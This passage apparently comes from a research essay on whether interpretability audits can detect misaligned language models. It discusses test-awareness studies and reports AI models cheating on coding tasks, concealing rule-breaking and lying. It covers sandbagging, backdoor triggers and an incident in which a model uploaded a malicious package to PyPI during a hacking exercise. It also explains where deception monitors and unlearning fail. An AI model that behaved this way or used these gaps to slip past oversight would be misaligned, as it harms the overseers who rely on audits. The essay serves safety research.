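### How often, and with what effect?

Later audits used other tools to look for the same thing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes took a situation for a test without saying so, and the researchers corroborated their case studies with independent methods.

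Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the recognition of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share of transcripts at that level as 43 per cent, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

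cheema objects that this shows neither how much the model's behaviour changed nor in which direction. The objection is sound. A judge who reads that the model "treats this as a test" just before it refuses a request can connect the two, but the model might have refused anyway. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments used far fewer scenarios and give a less complete picture of how common the recognition is, but they did measure what happened when researchers suppressed it.

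An evaluator can also measure the effect of test awareness without looking inside the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task, stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the result tentative and chose an artificial task on which the models were known to cheat. The models were also told about the test, and they may respond differently when they only suspect one.

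A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two results. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated reduced a model's covert actions. In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that the effect in Gemini depended on how the model interpreted the environment's purpose. It took more unethical actions when it treated a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise. A feature labelled "this is artificial" could therefore reduce unethical actions in one scenario and increase them in another, so an auditor can't infer its effect from the label.

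### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, includes evidence closer to the invented "concealment" feature. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the card, researchers identified features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). An automated pipeline regularly sampled transcripts from late in training and flagged those on which these features were unusually active. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, puts the threshold at the 99th percentile and lists findings that include strategic manipulation and attempts to bypass security measures. In some episodes, features for guilt or shame were active while the model broke a rule.

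The pipeline uses features as leads, so the number of flags doesn't measure how common deception is. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of all transcripts, one in a hundred will exceed it even if the model never deceives anyone.

Anthropic also draws the stronger conclusion, as *Section 4a* summarises it, that representations of rule violation, concealment and manipulation were regularly active while the model did something it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. If the labels are right, an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed relevant evidence. But a feature for concealment might also fire because the surrounding text is about hidden files or restricted access. Hoffend's comparison with an unmodified model showed how much of an apparent concealment signal can come from wording alone. The equivalent control here would be transcripts with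 similar files and commands in which the model had permission to do what it did.

The card's causal evidence concerns emotions. Steering with positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common, and steering with negative ones made them less common. This is evidence that emotion-related directions affect behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the concealment features contribute to concealing anything. Anthropic also used a model that puts activations into words, and treated a concept as well supported if it came up consistently at many tokens. This repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring tokens share much of their context and a mistaken description at one is likely to recur at the next.

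### What did Claude Mythos 5 take to be real?

In 2026, several Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Its written reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had attacked real targets by mistake. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a fuller investigation in September, because it had inferred the model's beliefs from what it wrote.

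The investigators used two interpretability tools, an NLA and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Where the model described its environment as simulated, the lens showed words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control. About seven tenths of the signal was therefore also present in the control. The NLA indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text called it simulated.

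One of those descriptions mentions "a real Stripe Checkout page", which may mean only that a working payment page had loaded. The researchers could check how often this happens by applying the NLA to runs in which the internet really is simulated. If the NLA described the environment as real in 15 per cent of those runs, the 19 per cent in the incident would mean little.

The researchers also looked for signs that the models were rationalising, or constructing reasons to justify continuing. They asked a second model whether it would carry on if its target were real. It answered no in 225 of 300 replies but continued anyway in 210 of those 225, and the NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of the 210. As a control, the researchers checked replies in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, and they found no reliable sign. If these were the other 15 replies,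 the control was too small, because at a rate of 10 in 210, a sample of 15 would contain no case about half the time. For Mythos 5, 103 of 2,430 answers showed the sign. Anthropic notes that this could be harmless, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and "building a justification" may simply describe that text.

Anthropic calls this evidence weak and trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The causal tests in the investigation changed the transcript and left the activations alone:

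- Separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. They judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly done so for about 1 per cent of actions.
- Just before the model committed to the upload, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replies acknowledging that it might be rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way.
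- When a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route.
- A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came last, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier.

Even if the NLA was accurate and Mythos 5 did represent the internet as possibly real, a hidden suspicion would not by itself explain the attack, because openly acknowledging that possibility hardly changed the model's actions. The effect of the reminder suggests that the model kept going because of its own recent activity. To show that an internal representation contributed to the attack, researchers would have to alter that representation at the point of decision and compare the attack rates.

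In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes acted recklessly and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware of breaking rules as it did so. Yet testing before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that seen in the later incidents. Evidence about what accompanies a behaviour doesn't show how far the behaviour will go in untested situations. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

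Outsiders need access to activations to check such findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, relied only on Anthropic's written report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. METR's later agreement to investigate the incidents includes transcripts and interviews with employees. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute independently reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs at the institute. Its findings appeared alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

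### What do the laboratories count as enough?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for those problems. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. It still allows open-ended exploration that has a time limit and ends with a proxy task as a check. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gave the Sonnet 4.5 investigation as an influential example.

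By this standard, a feature has to improve the result of a task. Suppose the coding assistant misreports its tests in 2 per cent of evaluations, and in 12 per cent when the auditor suppresses a feature for artificial scenarios. After release, the true rate is 13 per cent. Suppressing the feature predicted that rate well, and for this purpose the auditor doesn't need to know exactly what the feature represents. But if a more realistic prompt had also given 12 per cent, using the feature would not have improved the prediction.

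Anthropic's December 2026 priorities put monitoring for unspoken misalignment and investigating root causes first. A feature used for monitoring has to flag misalignment, and its error rates have to be measured on transcripts whose text looks innocent. These transcripts are the hardest to label because an auditor can't tell from the text which ones are misaligned. Planted flaws can provide some labelled cases, but those cases may not be realistic.

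Finding the root cause of a behaviour requires more than a feature that predicts it. The auditor has to show that the feature contributes to the behaviour in unsteered runs, and then show what in training produced it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning in a separate test, which supports a remedy but does not establish the original cause.

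The main objection to the pragmatic standard is that a method can succeed at a task for the wrong reason. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers pursue both understanding and a measurable score, they end up prioritizing the score. Methods then stay in use because they beat simple baselines, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The essay's example is the NLA, whose reports of a model's thoughts can be made up and don't show which part of an activation led to a description.

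Mislabelling a feature could do damage in the case of the coding assistant. Suppose the feature that the auditor suppressed tracks suspicion of wrongdoing, and the match between 12 and 13 per cent was a coincidence. The developer, believing that the assistant recognises tests, spends months making the tests more realistic, but the tests still don't catch the false reports. The next version behaves differently, and the prediction fails without anyone knowing why.

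A pragmatist can reply that the fault lies in the choice of task, since a full account of the mechanism can also be wrong and nobody would find out without testing it on a task. The auditor should choose a task on which the rival explanations predict different results. For example, the auditor could rewrite the test scenarios to remove every sign that they are artificial while leaving the temptation to misreport unchanged. If the feature tracks artificial scenarios, it should become less active and suppressing it should have less effect. If it tracks wrongdoing, neither should change much. This method works only for explanations that somebody has thought of, which is a reason to keep some exploratory research. A commenter on DeepMind's post goes further, arguing that the uses of the most important discoveries are almost impossible to identify in advance.

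## What can an auditor conclude when no suspicious feature is found?

Suppose the "concealment" feature and narrower related features stayed inactive through ten thousand trial tasks, and no other feature looked suspicious. The auditor then has no flagged transcript to check, so how strongly this result supports the claim that the coding assistant conceals nothing depends on how often the method would have caught a real case.

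### How far silence lowers suspicion

Before the audit, the auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant conceals its mistakes. The detector is the whole procedure, including the tasks, the dictionary and the threshold. It catches 60 per cent of assistants that conceal mistakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that don't.

Out of 1,000 such assistants, 100 conceal mistakes and 900 don't. The detector stays silent on 40 of the 100 and on 855 of the 900. So 40 of the 895 silent results, or about 4.5 per cent, come from assistants that conceal mistakes. In general, if π is the suspicion before the audit, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the suspicion after a silent result is

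π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

The audit has roughly halved the suspicion. A more sensitive detector would lower it much further:

| Sensitivity | Suspicion after a silent result |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.6% |
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The detector needs a sensitivity of about 91 per cent to bring the suspicion below 1 per cent. Reducing false alarms would barely help, since a detector with none would still leave the suspicion at 4.3 per cent. How far a clearance can be trusted depends almost entirely on how many cases the detector misses, whereas the false-alarm rate mattered most for an alarm on a rare concept.

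Missed detections are the hardest errors to count, because measuring sensitivity requires known examples, and an auditor worried about an unknown form of concealment has none.

### Features against simple probes

An auditor with some labelled examples can look for missed cases by comparing the features with a linear probe, a classifier that needs no dictionary. Training finds a list of weights w, and the probe's reading is the weighted sum w · h. If the probe detects a concept that no feature detects, the activations contain information that the features do not isolate.

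In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison on Gemma-2-9B, using detectors for harmful intent in users' requests. They trained the detectors on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others, including harmless requests that look harmful. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

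The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new data. The best single feature did worse, and combinations of five or more features scored slightly below the probe. These combinations were nearly perfect on familiar data, but their scores fell more than the probe's on new data. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few clear concepts should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of this result and similar ones elsewhere.

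The comparison slightly understates what features can do. The researchers learned from one feature that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so they removed this clue and others like it before training the probe. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without a dictionary could also expose such patterns, and that detectors built from features did not consistently beat simple baselines.

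Marks, who worked on Anthropic's auditing game, objects that these experiments don't test whether a dictionary is complete, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that transfer better. Marks would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a detector may use. The objection limits what the results show about dictionaries in general, but an auditor who relied on the features in these experiments would still have missed cases that a probe caught.

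Later work finds the two methods closer together, but mainly because both do badly on unfamiliar lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained detectors on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table shows their simplest detector on Gemma-2-27B, reading either the activations or the features of a dictionary with 131,072 entries:

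| Kind of lie | AUROC, activations | AUROC, features | Lies caught, activations | Lies caught, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that lies tended to score lower than honest replies. In the last row, a low score was therefore, if anything, a sign of lying, and an auditor would have been wrong to find it reassuring.

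A probe can fail to detect deception even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in a small Llama model. It scored only 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, while a probe trained on sandbagging scored 0.869. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model describe 100 of the main directions in the training data and kept the 19 that seemed most likely to apply elsewhere.

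A probe limited to those 19 directions scored 0.662 on sandbagging. On false reports about insider trading, the same restriction raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881. This is close to the test Marks wanted, although the directions did not come from a sparse autoencoder. The results suggest that descriptions can help a detector transfer, but the remaining gap on sandbagging is large.

### What the dictionary leaves out

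A detector that reads only features cannot use anything in the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ. A linear probe on the full activations can, because its reading splits into two parts:

w · h = w · ĥ + w · e

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) reports that a public dictionary for Gemma-2-9B reproduced the model's activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 and a normalised squared error of 0.21. The dictionary captures most of the signal, but if a probe's weights align with the missing part, an auditor who looked only at the features would lose most of that probe's reading.

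Smith and colleagues measured how much performance a probe for harmful intent loses in this way. When they trained the probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, its performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar data, which was hard to notice, but by 0.048 on new data.

The usual quality measures for a dictionary don't show whether it has lost a particular concept. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes two of them. The first is the share of variance explained, usually calculated as

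1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average of the activations. The second, loss recovered, measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations, with 0 per cent for a dictionary that always returns zeros and 100 per cent for a perfect one.

Both are averages over many tokens. Suppose concealment accounts for 5 per cent of the variance on the tokens where it occurs, and it occurs on one token in 100,000. A dictionary that lost the concept completely would explain only 0.00005 percentage points less of the variance. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, which summarises the work by Kantamneni and colleagues, also warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

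Some of the error probably consists of concepts that the dictionary has not learned. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activations. The rest seemed to contain fewer unlearned features. In a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the known features. That percentage depends on the test's design and doesn't apply directly to a language model, but it shows how incomplete a dictionary can be.

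A rare concept is especially likely to be missing, since training a dictionary of limited size favors common ones. A concept can be rare in the training text even if it is common where the model is used. DeepMind trained its published dictionaries for chat models on web text formatted as user prompts, with none of the models' own replies. When Smith and colleagues continued the training on real conversations, single features became better at detecting harmful intent. A dictionary for the coding assistant could have the same problem if its training text contained few transcripts of software tests.

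Some researchers hoped auditors could clear a model through what Marks calls "enumerative safety", which relies on a complete and accurate account of the model's computation. Marks thinks that people who valued sparse autoencoders for this reason should now change their minds substantially. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts.

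### Concepts spread over many features

Even if the dictionary captures all the relevant information, no single feature may look suspicious. Suppose concealment raises the activation of each of 100 features by 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the difference in Hoffend's strongest example. An auditor would probably not notice any of them. If the features otherwise vary independently, their sum rises by

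100 × 0.3 / √100 = 3 standard deviations

which is easy to detect. A linear probe can add up many weak signals like this, while an auditor who reads features one at a time cannot. Absorption is one known cause of such spreading, because a general concept can end up partly inside many specific features.

When Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively about whether statements were true, they found that influence on its answers was spread across many features. They chose features that both aligned with a truth probe and strongly influenced the answer. Ablating 16 of these changed 13 per cent of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for random features. Ablating the 16 features closest to the probe's direction changed only 6 per cent. An auditor who chose features by their similarity to a probe would therefore have been monitoring mostly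 features with little effect on the answers.

Moustafa and colleagues tried to remove the signal for lying from the activations by repeatedly finding and deleting the direction that best separated lies from honest replies. On several test sets, detection afterwards was close to its original level, which suggests that the activations carry the signal along more than a few directions.

### Deception features that stay silent during lies

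*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the dictionary features labelled as deception did not fire when the model lied. The researchers gave language models the transcript of an invented political game in which each player secretly belongs to one of two parties. The model is the hidden leader of one party, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. It would probably lose the game by telling the truth. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

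For Gemma 2, the researchers examined a published dictionary with automated labels. The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive in most of the lies. Only one expected feature, labelled as concerning secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

They then steered more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, most of them chosen because their labels related to deception, dishonesty or hidden identity. Fully suppressing any single deception feature did not make the model honest. The same procedure could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering itself worked. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but also made the text much less coherent.

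One explanation is that the labels come from texts about deception, so a feature that fires on stories of betrayal may have little to do with the model itself lying. The model may also represent the situation mainly as playing a game, particularly because the prompt tells it to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction rules out conclusions about spontaneous deception. They also suggest that the model may rely on the relevant features so heavily that it can't play the game when they are suppressed.

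The evidence is preliminary. The researchers ran 2 to 30 games per model and didn't report each feature's firing rate, so we can't calculate sensitivity from the study. The one reliable feature might also have fired on honest replies, since the game is about secrets. But a few clear failures are enough to show that an auditor can't clear a model by assuming that a feature labelled "deception" will fire when the model deceives.

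In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues compared replies in which a simulated stockbroker made an insider trade with replies in which it refused. Average feature activations separated the two groups even without labels. The features that differed most concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation and trading. The researchers see the separation as a sign that unlabelled features can help assess risk. But the features may only reflect the difference between placing an order and declining to, so the result doesn't show that they would detect a concealed trade.

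### Inputs that never call up the concern

Even a perfect feature will also not activate if the audited replies contain no concealment. In an earlier example, the assistant concealed something in 100 out of a million replies. An audit of 10,000 replies from the same traffic would contain one such case on average, and would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

If a perfect detector finds no cases in n tasks, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tasks, that is 3 in 10,000. If the detector catches only 60 per cent of cases, the limit rises to 5 in 10,000, which would allow up to 500 concealing replies a day if the assistant gives a million replies a day. The auditor also has to assume that the trial tasks are a fair sample of real use, which is false if the assistant recognises the tests and behaves differently.

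It also fails for a backdoor if the trial tasks don't contain the trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. A direction built from general questions that earlier researchers had used to detect such models worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real user would not know the trigger.

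Besides jailbreaks and gibberish, testingthewaters wants interpretability methods tested on glitch tokens, which are unusual tokens that make a model behave strangely, and on texts that are especially important in training, such as system prompts. An auditor can add all of these to the trial tasks. But nobody can list every trigger, so an inactive feature supports a claim only about the inputs in the audit and others like them.

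### Why repeating the check adds little

The auditor might try to strengthen a clearance by repeating the check on new tasks. If the checks were independent, each one that found no suspicious feature would multiply the odds of concealment by 0.4/0.95, or 0.42. Three such results would lower the probability of concealment from 10 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

Checks with the same dictionary are not independent, because a concept missing from the dictionary is missing every time. Suppose the dictionary has no usable feature for the way 30 per cent of mistake-concealing assistants hide their mistakes, and that each check has a six-in-seven chance of catching any of the others. A single check then still catches 60 per cent overall. Suppose also that an honest assistant that passes the first check passes the later ones too.

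| Silent checks | Suspicion if the checks are independent | Suspicion with the same dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.4% |

No number of further checks with the same dictionary can bring the suspicion below about 3.4 per cent. An auditor who treated the three checks as independent would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of four.

A larger dictionary helps less than an auditor might expect. Engels and colleagues found that larger sparse autoencoders mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones. Another dictionary trained on the same text also leaves out the same situations, and a second detector run on the same tasks will miss the same triggers.

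The auditor gains more from a method with different weaknesses. A linear probe can detect information that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and a search of the training data doesn't depend on the model's activations. The auditor can also read the assistant's written reasoning, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

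### Capabilities that a model has but does not use

An auditor can at least look for deception in transcripts where it might have occurred, because deception is something a model does. But a dangerous capability can be present in a model that never uses it. An assistant capable of attacking a power grid may spend ten thousand tasks fixing spreadsheets, and the auditor should not expect a feature for such attacks to activate during that work.

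Even on relevant questions, whether a feature is active or inactive is only weak evidence about capability. A model has to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it, so an active feature may show only that the model recognises the topic. If the feature stays inactive, the knowledge may still be spread over many other features. The model may also falsely deny having the knowledge, and the detectors of Moustafa and colleagues did worst on that kind of lie.

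Unlearning can make a capability seem absent. It is further training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Researchers often test the result with *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If a model's score falls to the level of guessing, the unlearning seems to have worked.

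Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for the cybersecurity questions. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* that 14 of 23 such models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the unlearning.

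Comparing neurons before and after the training helped show how each method lowered the score. Shone and Dunlap find that unlearning which generalises seems to work like a backdoor, with the hazardous topic triggering a worse answer. Their evidence covers only the methods and questions they tested, so some other method might still remove knowledge completely. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* had earlier concluded, similarly, that the techniques of the time were closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information.

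Microsoft Research found the same problem without examining a model's internals. Its *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that standard tests can suggest a model has forgotten something when differently worded questions show that it has not. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the supposedly forgotten information was recovered in up to 84.3 per cent of tests.

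Suppose the developer of the coding assistant has used unlearning to remove its knowledge of cyberattacks. The assistant now scores 25 per cent on questions with four options, as expected from guessing, and features related to attacks stay inactive. The auditor can report that the assistant did not show the knowledge in these tests, and can describe how hard the testers tried to bring it out. To claim that the knowledge is gone, the auditor would need evidence that skilled people also fail to recover it after determined attempts using several methods. Until then, the auditor should describe the unlearning as a safeguard that somebody may be able to get around.
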